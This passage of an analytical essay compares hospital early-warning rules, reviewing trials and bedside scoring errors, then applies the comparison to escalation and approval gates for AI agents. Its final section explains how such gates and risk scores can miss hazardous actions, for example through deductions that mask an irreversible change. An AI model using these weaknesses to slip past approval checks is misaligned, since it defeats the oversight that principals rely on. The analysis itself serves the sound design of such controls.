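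This is a more careful use of a single sign than either an automatic emergency call or the Veterans Health Administration's policy. The extreme reading prompts someone to look for the cause, which determines what happens next. A breathing rate of 32 from a panic attack, for example, doesn't have to lead to treatment for sepsis. But a skilled clinician has to be available quickly, and the patient's grade stays "low" until they arrive.

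NICE also allows for signs that NEWS2 doesn't measure. Mottled or ashen skin, blue lips, and a rash that doesn't fade under pressure are each high-risk criteria in the community. In hospital, clinicians have reason to consider a higher risk level than the total suggests if a patient has any one of these signs, is getting worse, or hasn't improved after treatment.

There is little direct evidence for this use of the single 3. In its research recommendations, NICE says it found no evidence on using NEWS2 to grade the risk from suspected sepsis, and it is particularly concerned about the lack of data on patients who score 3 points in one sign. The Portsmouth results come from hospital patients in general, and a very fast breathing rate may well be more dangerous in someone with an infection. NICE has asked researchers to study the success and safety of NEWS2 in these patients over 5 to 10 years.

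## Trials and ward studies of patient outcomes

A more accurate rule saves more patients only if staff answer the alert, the patient has something treatable, and the treatment works. Several large studies have measured patient outcomes when hospitals introduce a warning system, and the results are mostly disappointing. These studies are also a weak guide to which rule to choose, because nearly all of them compare having a warning system with not having one.

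### The MERIT trial

The best-known trial tested a medical emergency team that nurses called using single-parameter criteria. The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomised 23 Australian hospitals, twelve to set up a team and eleven to carry on as usual. The calling criteria were close to the typical set in the first section, except that the upper limit for breathing rate was 36 breaths a minute instead of 30.

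In the trial described in *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009), the investigators counted events for two months, spent four months preparing staff in the MET hospitals, and then compared the MET and control hospitals over six months with the teams in operation. They did not publicise the trial in the control hospitals, whose cardiac arrest teams continued as before. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unplanned moves to intensive care and unexpected deaths. Arrests and deaths counted only if the patient had no do-not-resuscitate order.

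| Per 1,000 admissions | Control hospitals | MET hospitals | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Main outcome (any of the three events) | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.640 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.736 |
| Unplanned moves to intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.599 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.752 |

Calls nearly tripled, but the differences in outcome were small enough to be due to chance. Even these differences probably overstate the team's benefit, because the MET hospitals had fewer events at baseline. In Chen and colleagues' figures for each hospital, the average rate of the main outcome fell by almost the same amount in both groups, from 7.1 to 5.9 per 1,000 in the control group and from 6.6 to 5.3 in the MET group.

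That result doesn't rule out a benefit from emergency teams. The 2021 Cochrane review *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital* gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.98 for this outcome, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.16, so the team could have cut the odds of an event by about a sixth or raised them by about as much. MERIT randomised hospitals instead of patients, and the hospitals' event rates during the six months ranged from 1.3 to 15.0 per 1,000 admissions. Variation that wide could easily obscure a modest effect.

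The MET hospitals also didn't call the team often, as the 30% call rate in the first section suggests. Holland and Kellett cite an argument that a team needs more than 25 calls per 1,000 admissions to succeed, and that a mature system should have at least 40. The MET hospitals made 8.7, including calls for cardiac arrests.

The control hospitals may have improved because care was getting better everywhere, or because the two baseline months were unusually bad. Either way, the trial compared the MET hospitals with a group that was also changing.

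Two later analyses of the MERIT data look kinder to the team, though I wouldn't put much weight on either.

Chen and colleagues asked whether hospitals with more events at baseline improved more. In the MET hospitals, every 10 extra events per 1,000 admissions at baseline was associated with a further fall of 5.9, while the control hospitals showed no such linear relationship. Emergency teams might therefore help most where care is worst, but the pattern could also reflect regression to the mean, since a hospital that has had an unusually bad two months will usually look better afterwards whatever anyone does.

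The published rates fit this second explanation fairly well. Three hospitals had baseline rates above 14 per 1,000, two in the MET group and one in the control group. Without them, an unweighted calculation gives a further fall of about 4 events for every 10 at baseline in both groups. Chen and colleagues found the pattern in both groups for cardiac arrests, with a further fall of 9.5 in control hospitals and 7.4 in MET hospitals.

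The other analysis, *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009), found that each 10% increase in the share of emergency calls that came early was associated with 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths per 10,000 admissions. It found no such relationship for unplanned moves to intensive care or the combined outcome. The fall in arrests is fairly large, given that the MET hospitals had about 13 per 10,000 admissions. However, if "early" means before an arrest, a hospital with fewer arrests will automatically have a higher share of early calls, even if those calls achieved nothing.

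MERIT can't show which rule is better, because the hospitals in its intervention group introduced a medical emergency team and single-parameter criteria together, and no hospital had the same team with an aggregate score. A score might have done better if the criteria missed too many patients, but probably not if the main problem was that nurses didn't call.

### NEWS and cardiac arrests in England

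A study of English hospitals comes closer to comparing rules, because all the hospitals already had a warning system. In *Type of Track and Trigger system and incidence of in-hospital cardiac arrest*, Hogan, Hutchings and colleagues (2020) compared hospitals using NEWS with hospitals using any other system. Their records cover 106 hospitals from 2009 to 2015, with 13,059,865 admissions and 22,057 cardiac arrests on wards. While contributing data, 52 hospitals switched to NEWS, 42 never used it, and 12 used it throughout.

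Hospitals using NEWS had 9.4% fewer arrests, after adjustment for the mix of patients, the season and the general trend (rate ratio 0.906, 95% confidence interval 0.861 to 0.954). The average was about 1.7 arrests per 1,000 admissions, so that is one fewer arrest in roughly 6,300 admissions.

Arrests were already falling by 7.4% a year, so the NEWS effect equals about 15 months of the existing trend. Hospitals switched at different times, which helps separate the effect of NEWS from that trend, but not from any improvements in training or staffing that hospitals made around the time they switched. Hogan and colleagues considered matching each hospital that switched with similar ones that didn't, but there were too few to match. They relied on a 2015 survey to determine which system each hospital had used in every quarter since 2009.

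A fall in arrests doesn't always mean that more patients survive, because the audit counted only arrests that a resuscitation team attended. If a high score leads a doctor and a dying patient to agree that staff won't attempt resuscitation, the patient's death no longer counts as an arrest. Hogan and colleagues cite studies in which a quarter to a third of rapid response visits led to a new limit on treatment. They regard this as a benefit of warning systems, which seems right, since it spares people a pointless and unpleasant procedure. But these decisions don't save lives, and without national figures on them nobody can say how much of the 9.4% they explain.

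NEWS made no detectable difference to survival. The ratio for surviving a hospital stay was 0.9999, with a confidence interval from 0.9982 to 1.0015. This is weaker evidence against NEWS than it looks, because even 13 million admissions were too few to show a benefit of the expected size. Only about 15% of patients survive an arrest in hospital, so if the whole reduction in arrests came from rescuing patients, NEWS would have prevented about 0.13 deaths per 1,000 admissions. The confidence interval allows for a gain of about 1.5 per 1,000, more than ten times as much.

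The study's main weakness for comparing aggregate scores with single-parameter criteria is its comparison group. Hogan and colleagues put every other system under "non-NEWS" without separating single-parameter criteria from local points scores, which English hospitals had been adapting for a decade. NEWS also includes a trigger for a score of 3 on any single parameter. The study is therefore better evidence for a standard national system than for aggregate scores as such.

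Hogan and colleagues also found that electronic systems were associated with 9.8% fewer arrests than paper ones, whichever rule they used. Electronic systems can require a full set of readings, add up the score correctly and, in some hospitals, alert a doctor directly. The association was less robust than the one for NEWS, and it lost statistical significance when the analysis included only hospitals that had changed systems. Still, how a hospital implements its rule may matter about as much as the choice of rule.

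### What the reviews conclude

The 2021 Cochrane review included 11 studies with 666,131 patients in 282 hospitals. It found low-certainty evidence from four randomised trials that a warning system with a response team may make little or no difference to hospital deaths, unplanned moves to intensive care, length of stay or cardiac arrests. The reviewers were moderately certain that such systems make little or no difference to the combined outcome, but that finding came from one trial, which supplied 80% of randomised patients.

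Older reviews reported much more favorable results. Holland and Kellett cite two, from 2007 and 2015, which concluded that response teams cut cardiac and respiratory arrests by around 40% and hospital deaths by 12% to 18%. Older and newer reviews probably differ in large part because they included different studies.

In their review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies that compared using NEWS or NEWS2 with not using it. Pooling eleven of them gave an odds ratio for death of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94), which appears to be a large benefit.

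But 17 of the 20 studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, with no control group. Many compared different times of year, so a hospital might compare a winter without NEWS to a summer with it. Only these before-and-after studies showed a fall in deaths. When Scott and colleagues removed results that had appeared only as conference abstracts, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (interval 0.78 to 1.07).

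The one randomised trial in their review, by Haegdorens and colleagues in Belgium, included 69,656 patients. Intervention hospitals introduced NEWS and a standard way of reporting a sick patient to a doctor, and ward nurses had four hours of training. Deaths did not differ between the groups, and the estimate for unplanned intensive care admissions slightly favoured the control group.

One randomised trial tested single-parameter criteria and another tested an aggregate score, and neither showed a benefit over usual care. These inconclusive results can't establish whether the two rules are equally effective or one is better. Each trial compared a package of rule, training and response with usual care, and the trials took place in different countries more than a decade apart.

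Scott and colleagues also cite an American before-and-after study of 85,322 patients in which a computer alerted the nurse when a patient's NEWS reached 7. The hazard ratio for death or an unplanned move to intensive care was 0.94 in the academic hospital and 0.90 in the community hospital, and neither reduction was statistically significant. Across the review, deaths fell more in studies that introduced NEWS as part of a package than in studies that introduced it alone. Most of that evidence is poor, but it fits the idea that a score needs an effective clinical response to reduce deaths.

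*Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest summary, an overview of 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. It concludes that scores are better than single-parameter criteria at identifying patients who will deteriorate or die, but that their effect on patient outcomes is uncertain. Hospitals usually make other changes when they introduce a score, so it is hard to tell whether the score itself caused any improvement.

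Cochrane concluded that these systems make little or no difference to arrests or unexpected intensive care admissions. The overview somewhat overstates this finding by reporting that the systems may reduce both.

### Calls on single signs in North Chicago

Gazmuri and colleagues make the boldest recent claim for single signs, that their hospital's warning signs outperformed NEWS and markedly reduced cardiac arrests. Few of their patients had high NEWS totals, yet 67% moved to a higher level of care. If NEWS would have missed so many patients who needed help, that would be a serious problem for aggregate scores.

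According to their methods section, they gave NEWS points only for the signs that had triggered each call, which nearly guarantees low totals. Low oxygen saturation or a high oxygen requirement could score 5 points, and any other sign at most 3. A single sign had triggered 137 of the 182 calls, so none of those patients could have reached a total of 7, however ill they were. At most 45 calls could have reached 7, and 10 did.

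Gazmuri and colleagues gave each triggering sign the maximum points and argue that this favours NEWS. It does for the triggering sign, but their method leaves out the milder abnormalities that an aggregate score is meant to count. For example, a patient who breathes 32 times a minute might also have a pulse of 112, a temperature of 38.4°C and an oxygen saturation of 94% on air. A nurse would score this patient 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, enough to call an emergency team. Under the study's method, a call for the same patient's fast breathing would score 3 and count as low risk.

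The longer list of signs makes the comparison even harder, because only 5 of the 14 have a counterpart in NEWS. A hospital could add most of the others to NEWS as separate reasons to call. Staff who use NEWS can already escalate when they are worried, but the study tested NEWS without that safeguard.

The 67% figure also combines different kinds of transfer. Of the 122 patients who moved, 58 went to intensive care and 57 went to the emergency department, mostly from the hospital's nursing home. Sending a sick nursing-home resident to an emergency department is sensible, but it doesn't show that the patient needed a critical care team.

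The claim about cardiac arrests was not tested against a control group or an earlier period. If arrests are unusually rare at this hospital, the rule is only one possible reason. The 182 calls amount to 51 per 1,000 admissions, or 35 without the patients sent to the emergency department, and either figure is at least four times the rate in MERIT's MET hospitals. Intensive care staff run the system and have revised it for more than 20 years, often after something went wrong. A hospital that made as many calls, and ran and revised its system in the same way, might do just as well with an aggregate score.

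One argument for single signs is speed. A nurse who sees one alarming reading can call for help at once, without charting a full set of observations and waiting for a computer to calculate a score. Gazmuri and colleagues blame such delays for some of the disappointing results with NEWS. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much time their system saved.

### What a direct comparison would need

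A fair trial would give every hospital the same response team and training, and randomise only the calling rule. It would also set the thresholds so that both rules produced about the same number of calls, because otherwise one rule might appear better only because it triggered more calls. Holland and Kellett doubt that an ethics committee would now approve a definitive trial of response systems, but this objection is weaker when every patient has access to a team and only the calling rule differs.

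The bigger obstacle is the size of the trial needed. Suppose, for illustration, that one rule flags 10 more of every 100 patients who are heading for an event, that staff respond to half of those extra alerts, and that they prevent the event in a quarter of the patients they reach. That rule would then prevent 10 × ½ × ¼ = 1.25 more events in every 100. At an event rate like MERIT's, a trial would need about 18 million admissions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this effect, before allowing for differences between hospitals.

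A trial could use far fewer patients if it measured something closer to the decision, such as the time from the first abnormal reading to a review by a skilled clinician. That would show whether one rule brings help sooner, but not whether the help benefits patients.

Better detection might not save proportionally more lives, because some patients are easier to save than others. Holland and Kellett think deaths among patients with very high scores are probably less preventable. The overdose patients in Oslo, by contrast, often had one dangerous sign and nearly always recovered with treatment. A rule that catches fewer patients could save as many lives if it catches more of the treatable ones.

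## How staff use the rules at the bedside

In the accuracy studies, a computer applied each rule to complete sets of readings. On a ward, a nurse has to take the readings, convert them to points, add them up and then decide whether to call someone. Smith and colleagues warn that their result in favour of NEWS might not hold when people do this work. Single-parameter criteria don't use points, so a hospital choosing between the designs has to allow for the mistakes staff make with a points table.

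### Errors in the total

Staff often make mistakes when they calculate early warning scores. Smith and Oakey (2006) studied a hospital that introduced a score during an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, and found errors in more than 20% of the totals. For many sets of observations, staff had not calculated a total.

In *Calculating early warning scores*, a classroom study by Prytherch, Smith and colleagues (2006), participants worked out 84 scores with pen and paper and 84 with a handheld computer that did the scoring for them.

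| | Pen and paper | Handheld computer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with a wrong entry or an omission | 24 of 84 (29%) | 8 of 84 (10%) |
| Scores that pointed to the wrong clinical action | 12 of 84 (14%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |
| Average time for each set | 68 seconds | 43 seconds |

Wrong actions were about half as common as wrong scores because an error changes what staff should do only if it moves the total across a threshold. The computer's remaining errors presumably came from people typing in the wrong number or leaving one out. Some of the researchers had an interest in the device's success because it ran VitalPAC, the Portsmouth software, but a computer would probably still look up scores in a table more accurately than tired people.

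The 25 seconds saved on each set would add up to roughly 16 hours of nurses' time a day at the rate in the later Portsmouth records, about 2,360 sets daily. But the experiment didn't include a chart without scoring, so it can't show how much time a single-parameter rule would save or how many errors it would prevent.

Nurses seem to make more mistakes in scoring each sign than in adding up the scores. Edwards, McKay and Van Leuvan (2010), in *Modified Early Warning Scores*, found that addition was not the main source of error and recommended more training in scoring each sign. NEWS has 20 boundaries between bands for its five numerical signs, whereas the typical MET criteria have five limits for three signs, so nurses have far fewer chances to misread the MET chart.

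Sicker patients are more likely to have a wrong score. Kolic, Crane and colleagues (2015), in *Factors affecting response to National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, studied 370 patients during their first 24 hours on a British acute medical unit. According to a review by Credland, Dyson and Johnson (2018), *What are the patterns of compliance with Early Warning Track and Trigger Tools*, Kolic and colleagues found scoring errors for 18.9% of patients, and significantly more errors at high scores. One would expect this, because a very sick patient has more abnormal signs to score and add.

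These errors could be large enough to affect the choice of rule. In the Portsmouth comparison, NEWS with a threshold of 6 would lose its advantage over Bell's standard criteria if staff missed about a quarter of its true alerts through mistakes but applied Bell's limits perfectly. Missing about a sixth would eliminate its advantage over the best of the modified MET limits.

Scoring failures on some paper charts have been common enough to distort a comparison between the two rules. Credland and colleagues describe a study by Odell of 123 cardiac arrests in a British hospital. Staff had recorded a score for 103 of the patients, and 25 of those scores were wrong. Fifteen of the 25 should have brought a clinical response if the nurse had calculated them correctly. Another 20 patients had no score, so a scoring failure could have hidden a trigger in up to 35 of the 123 arrests (28%). Staff would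 also have missed some single-parameter triggers, so this is an upper estimate of the effect on the comparison.

### Whether two observers reach the same answer

A rule is more useful if two nurses who examine the same patient reach the same decision. Four raters tested this on the general wards of one hospital, using MET criteria, the Modified Early Warning Score and a simpler points score called ASSIST. They examined 114 patients to see whether the raters agreed with one another, and 45 to see whether each rater was consistent.

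The raters reached only fair agreement on the total scores. They agreed better on whether a patient had met the trigger, because different totals can lead to the same decision. Totals of 1 and 2, for example, are both below a threshold of 5. Percentage agreement was highest for the MET criteria, followed by ASSIST and then the Modified Early Warning Score, so the simpler rules were more reliable.

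But percentage agreement overstates the reliability of a rule that rarely triggers a call. Suppose two raters ignored the patient and called at random. If each called for 5% of patients, they would agree 90.5% of the time, nearly always because neither called. If each called for 20%, they would agree only 68% of the time. Part of the MET criteria's higher agreement may therefore come from their extreme limits, which trigger few calls.

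Correcting the raters' arithmetic improved their agreement, so calculating the scores by computer would remove part of the disagreement, but raters would still differ on the readings themselves. Agreement on most individual signs was only fair to moderate, and both kinds of rule depend on those signs.

### Readings that nobody takes

Nurses sometimes add up an early warning score when readings are missing, which treats the missing signs as normal. Credland and colleagues report that in a Danish hospital, 12 of 132 patients had a total score even though at least one required reading was missing. Another 12 had all their readings but no total. Staff could have applied a single-parameter rule to the readings available in both groups.

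A fixed schedule improves the recording of vital signs, but most measurements are still incomplete or contain errors. In a Dutch hospital, ten wards measured vital signs three times a day, while eight did so when staff thought it necessary. On the wards with a fixed schedule, 483 of 3,585 measurements (13.5%) were complete and free of errors, compared with 8 of 3,013 (0.3%) on the others.

A patient can also deteriorate between sets of observations, and neither rule can detect this until the next set is taken. Hands and colleagues examined 950,043 sets of observations in a British hospital that already recorded them electronically. Only 13% were taken between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., a period that makes up 29% of the day. Patients with the highest scores, around 9 or more, waited over four hours for their next observations in the daytime and over five at night. For comparison, the Royal College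 of Physicians asks for continuous monitoring at a total of 7.

Another Danish study in the review covered patients who later had a cardiac arrest, died unexpectedly or moved to intensive care without warning. The share whose observations followed the hospital's schedule fell from 83% at the lowest scores to 6% at the highest. This is partly because a ward can manage two rounds a day for everyone far more easily than hourly rounds for its sickest patients.

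### Triggers that nobody answers

Even a correct total helps a patient only if staff respond to it. Kolic and colleagues judged the clinical response inadequate for 96 of their 370 patients (25.9%). The response was worse for patients with high scores and for those admitted at a weekend. In Odell's study of cardiac arrests, staff failed to make the required referral in 39% of cases.

Credland and colleagues cite an Australian study in which the most common reason for not calling was that staff believed they had the situation under control. In other research, nurses feared raising a false alarm or looking incompetent, and some felt they had to justify a call to more senior people. Nurses also consider things that vital signs don't measure, such as bleeding, and often don't call again about a low-level score they have already reported.

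Most alerts are false alarms, so some of these decisions will have been right. Compliance studies count every departure from the protocol as a failure, which exaggerates the harm. But the failures before Odell's 123 arrests are hard to defend in this way, because all of those patients did go on to arrest.

The low call rate in MERIT shows that single-parameter criteria have the same problem as aggregate scores. Credland and colleagues left single-parameter systems out of their review, so it can't show whether nurses ignore one kind of trigger more than the other. Definitions of an adequate response also vary between the studies, and a ward doctor arriving an hour late is a different failure from nobody calling the emergency team.

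### Scores and calls in Wellington

In *A single-centre audit of early warning scores and medical emergency team activation*, Cook, Biggs and colleagues (2026) examined both the scoring and the calls at Wellington Regional Hospital in New Zealand. They recalculated the scores of 63 very ill medical and surgical patients admitted in 2022 and early 2023. Nurses had calculated and recorded 75.8% of the scores correctly, so the error rate was about the same as on paper in the classroom sixteen years earlier.

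The nurses' totals were only 0.19 points too low on average because errors in the two directions largely cancelled out, but the errors for individual patients could be much bigger. An expected 95% of the differences fell between 3.6 points too low and 3.3 points too high. Wellington ICU's *Early Warning Score System* requires an emergency call at a total of 10, so a patient who should score 10 could have a 7 on the chart.

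The hospital's rule required an emergency call on 47 occasions, and staff called the team on 22 of them. Only six of the 47 had a correct score on record, so staff made at least 16 of the 22 calls without a correct recorded score.

The hospital's other trigger may explain this. Wellington uses a combination system, so staff must also call the team when any one sign enters the chart's blue zone, which they can see without adding anything up. Others may have called because they were worried, or because even a wrong total was high enough to require a call. Cook and colleagues don't separate these reasons in their summary of the audit, but the result is at least a practical argument for keeping a single-sign trigger on a paper chart, because it still works when staff miscalculate the score.

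The figures look better when counted by patient. Of the 23 patients who met the criteria for a call, 20 got at least one. A patient can meet the criteria several times, and staff may see little point in calling again if the team has just visited and left a plan. The audit covered one hospital and stopped collecting cases from a service once it had ten patients with calls, so 20 of 23 may slightly overstate how often patients get a call. The call could also have come many hours after the patient first needed it.

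Cook and colleagues conclude that the hospital should give priority to automating both the scores and the calls.

### What computers fix

Jones and colleagues tested electronic scoring with automatic alerts on 1,481 patients in two British medical wards. Credland and colleagues report the results below, which compare the electronic system with an earlier period when the wards used paper.

| | Paper | Electronic, with alerts |
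|---|---|---|
| Scores calculated correctly | 81% | 100% |
| Patient checked again within an hour (score of 3–5) | 27% | 22% |
| Repeat check still not done after four hours | 9% | 10% |
| Required clinical response (score of 3–5) | 29% | 78% |

The electronic system eliminated scoring errors but didn't get nurses back to the bedside any sooner. Clinical response improved substantially, reaching 96% at scores above 5. However, the medical notes often left out when a doctor had arrived, so part of the increase may reflect better records. Even if the figures are accurate, about one patient in five with a score of 3 to 5 still didn't get the required response.

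Software can also reject an incomplete set of observations or remind a nurse when a set is overdue. It can't detect that somebody has guessed a breathing rate instead of counting it, and a wrong reading will make the total wrong even if the software adds the scores correctly.

Such a system greatly weakens the main practical argument for single-parameter criteria, because a computer can add seven numbers as easily as it can compare one number with a limit. These criteria still have an advantage when the nurse hasn't yet entered a full set of vital signs, when the system is down, or when one reading is so bad that it would be foolish to stop and measure the rest.

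A hospital can go further and have the computer call the team without waiting for a nurse to decide. Samsung Medical Center in Seoul did this with an aggregate score. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* found that the time between a patient's signs becoming abnormal and the call to the team fell significantly. Patients also had better outcomes, although this doesn't prove that the automatic calls were the cause. Automatic calls get around a nurse's fear of looking foolish, but they don't help a patient whose observations are late.

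Automatic calls also remove the nurse's chance to screen out false alarms. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of prediction tools for digital hospitals, describes a test of six scores as automated alarms on 34,898 patients in two American hospitals. Their positive predictive values ranged from below 1% to 21%, depending on the score and how it was used, and their sensitivity from 7% to 75%. Even at 21%, nearly four in five alarms would have been false. On a ward where nurses now screen out many false alarms, a team that answered every alarm would be much busier, and might in time start ignoring them too.

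An alert to the ward's own doctor therefore seems a safer first step than an automatic emergency call, at least at moderate scores. For very high totals or extreme single readings, avoiding a long delay is worth the risk of a needless visit.

### Worry as a reason to call

Both designs let staff call for help because they are worried about a patient, whatever the vital signs show. Smith and colleagues accept that these calls may make up a large share of the total. Some of the patients involved would have reached the threshold on an aggregate score, so a large share of calls for worry may mean that a hospital's single-parameter limits are too extreme, and not necessarily that nurses notice things no score could.

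Nurses can see that a patient is bleeding, looks grey or has changed since yesterday, none of which adds to the NEWS score. They can also act on worry without a full set of readings or a correctly added score, which avoids most of the failures described above.

A numerical rule may discourage calls based on worry. Credland and colleagues cite work by Braaten on patients who seem to be getting worse before their readings are bad enough to trigger a call. Staff often wait for more objective evidence, which delays treatment. A nurse who has to justify a call may find a score of 7 much easier to defend than a feeling, and may take a score of 2 as a reason not to call. If the rule includes worry, staff know that the hospital accepts it as a reason to call.

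However, worry is a poor substitute for numerical triggers because it depends on a nurse's experience and confidence. A new nurse on a night shift may miss a subtle change, or notice it and not dare to wake anyone. Automation doesn't replace worry either, since a computer that calls the team on vital signs alone can't respond to what a nurse has seen but not entered. A ward with automatic calls still needs a phone number that staff can ring themselves.

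## Escalation rules built for AI agents so far

Most AI agents are built around a large language model and act by running commands, sending messages and changing records. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that whenever an agent acts, it has also decided not to ask its principal.

An agent may need to ask because an instruction has two possible meanings, an action can't be undone, a mistake would affect many people, or it isn't sure of its answer. It must take such a reason seriously as well as notice it. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which grades risk awareness in agents' reasoning, has a separate grade for an agent that mentions a policy or safeguard without treating it as a concern.

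Designers of AI agents have developed much the same escalation rules as hospitals, including fixed triggers, points scores and combinations of the two. They have also tried estimating the probability of a mistake and weighing it against the burden of asking for help, a method few wards use.

### Fixed rules

The simplest design sorts actions in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that blocks every action on a forbidden list, approves every action on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. Designers classify actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. According to the same paper, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has five permission levels, ranging from one that asks the user about every dangerous action to one with no gates.

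An approval gate sends any action that matches no rule to a person, unlike a ward's rule, which triggers no call for a patient who meets no criterion. This protects against gaps in the lists, but it can produce so many requests that users start clicking "approve" without reading them.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent in production that uses fixed rules to decide when to hand a customer to a human. The language model can suggest a handoff, but ordinary code decides based on the state of the conversation, which includes a running count of the agent's requests for clarification. One keyword from the customer is not enough to trigger a handoff. Wu and colleagues don't publish the thresholds.

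They also avoid letting a single matching business rule determine the agent's answer, because such rules trigger too often when customer data are unreliable. Instead, they give the model a match as one piece of evidence, much as NICE treats a single score of 3 as a reason to look for the cause.

Human reviewers, helped by automated replays, judged the best version correct from start to finish in 90.5% of 200 test conversations. After launch, a review of production samples put the agent's accuracy at 89.5%, compared with 79.0% for the system it replaced. These figures cover whole conversations, so they can't show whether the agent hands over the right customers. Wu and colleagues say they haven't yet labelled enough data to measure the agent's choice of action fully.

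### Points for each risk factor

In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a points score that is also in production. Their software manages work orders for companies with several brands and many stores, and it gives agents 85 tools. Each tool has a base risk level of 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical), which the software adjusts for each action.

| Circumstance | Change in risk level |
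|---|---|
| Affects more than 10 records | +1 |
| Handles more than 5 items in a batch | +1 |
| Touches another brand's data | +1 |
| Overwrites published content | +1 |
| Can't be undone | +1 |
| Affects exactly one record | −1 |
| Stays within the agent's own store | −1 |

If the total is 2 or more, the software suspends the action until a person approves it; otherwise the action goes ahead at once. Forty of the 85 tools have triggers of this kind. One further rule blocks any action that crosses from one client company's data into another's, whatever the score.

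The number of warning signs needed depends on the tool. A medium-risk tool starts with 1 point, so touching another brand's data is enough to require approval, just as one extreme sign is enough under single-parameter criteria. A low-risk tool starts with 0 points and needs two warning signs, so the same table of points can also work like an aggregate score.

The deductions make masking worse than it is in NEWS, which has no negative points. If an agent uses a high-risk tool to make an irreversible change to one record in its own store, the total is 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the points rule lets the action go ahead. A separate setting marks 20 of the 85 tools as needing approval, which may catch some cases like this. Two factors also overlap, because a batch that changes 50 records gets one point for its size and another for the number of records.

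Over four weeks, agents made 1,247 calls to tools that change data, and Pan and Hou counted 23 needless requests for approval, or 1.8% of the calls. The share of requests that were needless would be a fairer figure. Their average escalation rate of 18.3% would mean about 228 requests, so roughly one in ten was needless, a far smaller share than on hospital wards.

However, Pan and Hou evaluated their own system and don't explain how they judged a request needless. They also don't report how many harmful actions went ahead without approval. A rule that never triggered a request would score a perfect 0% on their measure. The 100% accuracy they report for the cross-brand trigger only means that the software applied the rule as written. Their own example of a needless request is a cross-brand query by a headquarters manager.

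The same language model also attempted 50 tasks on both a conventional interface and the new one. With the new interface, the success rate, as judged by two human evaluators, rose from 64% to 88%, and the number of tasks needing human help fell from 11 to 3. But the new interface also changed how the agent searched for records and recovered from errors, so the experiment can't show what the points rule contributed.

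*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) specifies a finer score, from 0 to 100, with points for the resource, the context, the agent's recent history and unusual patterns of requests. At the standard setting, the protocol approves requests that score up to 39, escalates those that score 40 to 69, and denies the rest. A recent denial adds 20 points and an unusual frequency of requests adds 15, so the two together don't trigger an escalation without points from another source. Three denials within ten minutes also block the agent's further requests for a time, whatever they score.

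At least one group of designers has considered masking. *AURA* (2025) proposes a weighted average of an action's risks, with an optional measure of how concentrated they are. For example, ten equally weighted risks of 10 out of 100 average 10, as do one risk of 100 and nine of 0. The variance is 0 in the first case and 900 in the second, so a reviewer can see that the second average hides a serious risk.

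### High risk or high uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes a combination system. When an agent requests something that no existing policy covers, a second language model acts as a judge. It identifies the permissions the task needs, scores the risk and estimates its own uncertainty. If either the risk or the uncertainty passes its threshold, a human security officer reviews the request. Otherwise the system approves it automatically.

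Two invented cases use thresholds of 8.0 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. In the first, an agent responding to a security incident proposes changing a firewall (risk 9.5) and restoring a database (risk 7.0). The judge's uncertainty is 0.75. The request goes to a person, and either the firewall risk or the uncertainty would have been enough to send it there. In the second, an agent proposes reading sales leads and posting a count to a chat channel. Its highest risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so it goes ahead.

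In both cases the "composite" risk is the highest single risk, though Fleming and colleagues also allow a weighted sum. Taking the highest makes the whole design an "any one" rule. It has the same problem as in patient B's case, because it would approve a task that used five tools with a risk of 7.9 each and had an uncertainty of 0.59, even though every figure is just short of its limit.

An average would have the opposite weakness. The two tools in the firewall case average 8.25, which is above the threshold. Adding a harmless third tool with a risk of 2.0 lowers the average to 6.2, although the agent is still changing the firewall. Using the highest single risk seems safer, at least when the risks differ this much.

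Fleming and colleagues ran no experiment, so there are no data on how often the rule would trigger a call for help or whether it would do so at the right times. The rule also relies heavily on one model, which writes the plan and then scores its own uncertainty about it. If that model misinterprets the task, all its figures could be wrong at once.

### When the chance of a mistake is too high

An agent that can estimate its chance of being right doesn't need separate limits for risk and uncertainty. Suppose *p* is the probability that its decision is correct. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. If it asks, the cost is the principal's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the agent should act only when

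*p* ≥ 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If asking carries a loss of 1 and an error a loss of 20, the confidence threshold for acting without asking is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. For an agent that is 90% sure, the expected loss from acting is 0.10 × 20 = 2, twice the loss from asking. At 98% sure, the expected loss from acting is 0.4, and asking would waste the principal's time. If an error carried a loss of 4, the threshold would be 75%.

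The formula assumes that the agent's estimate is accurate, that the costs are known, and that the principal always gives the right answer. Overconfidence lowers the threshold in practice. With a 95% threshold, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 5 percentage points will act when its true chance is 90%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models four main prediction tasks: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. They checked the predictions against records of what people had done. Most prompts included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

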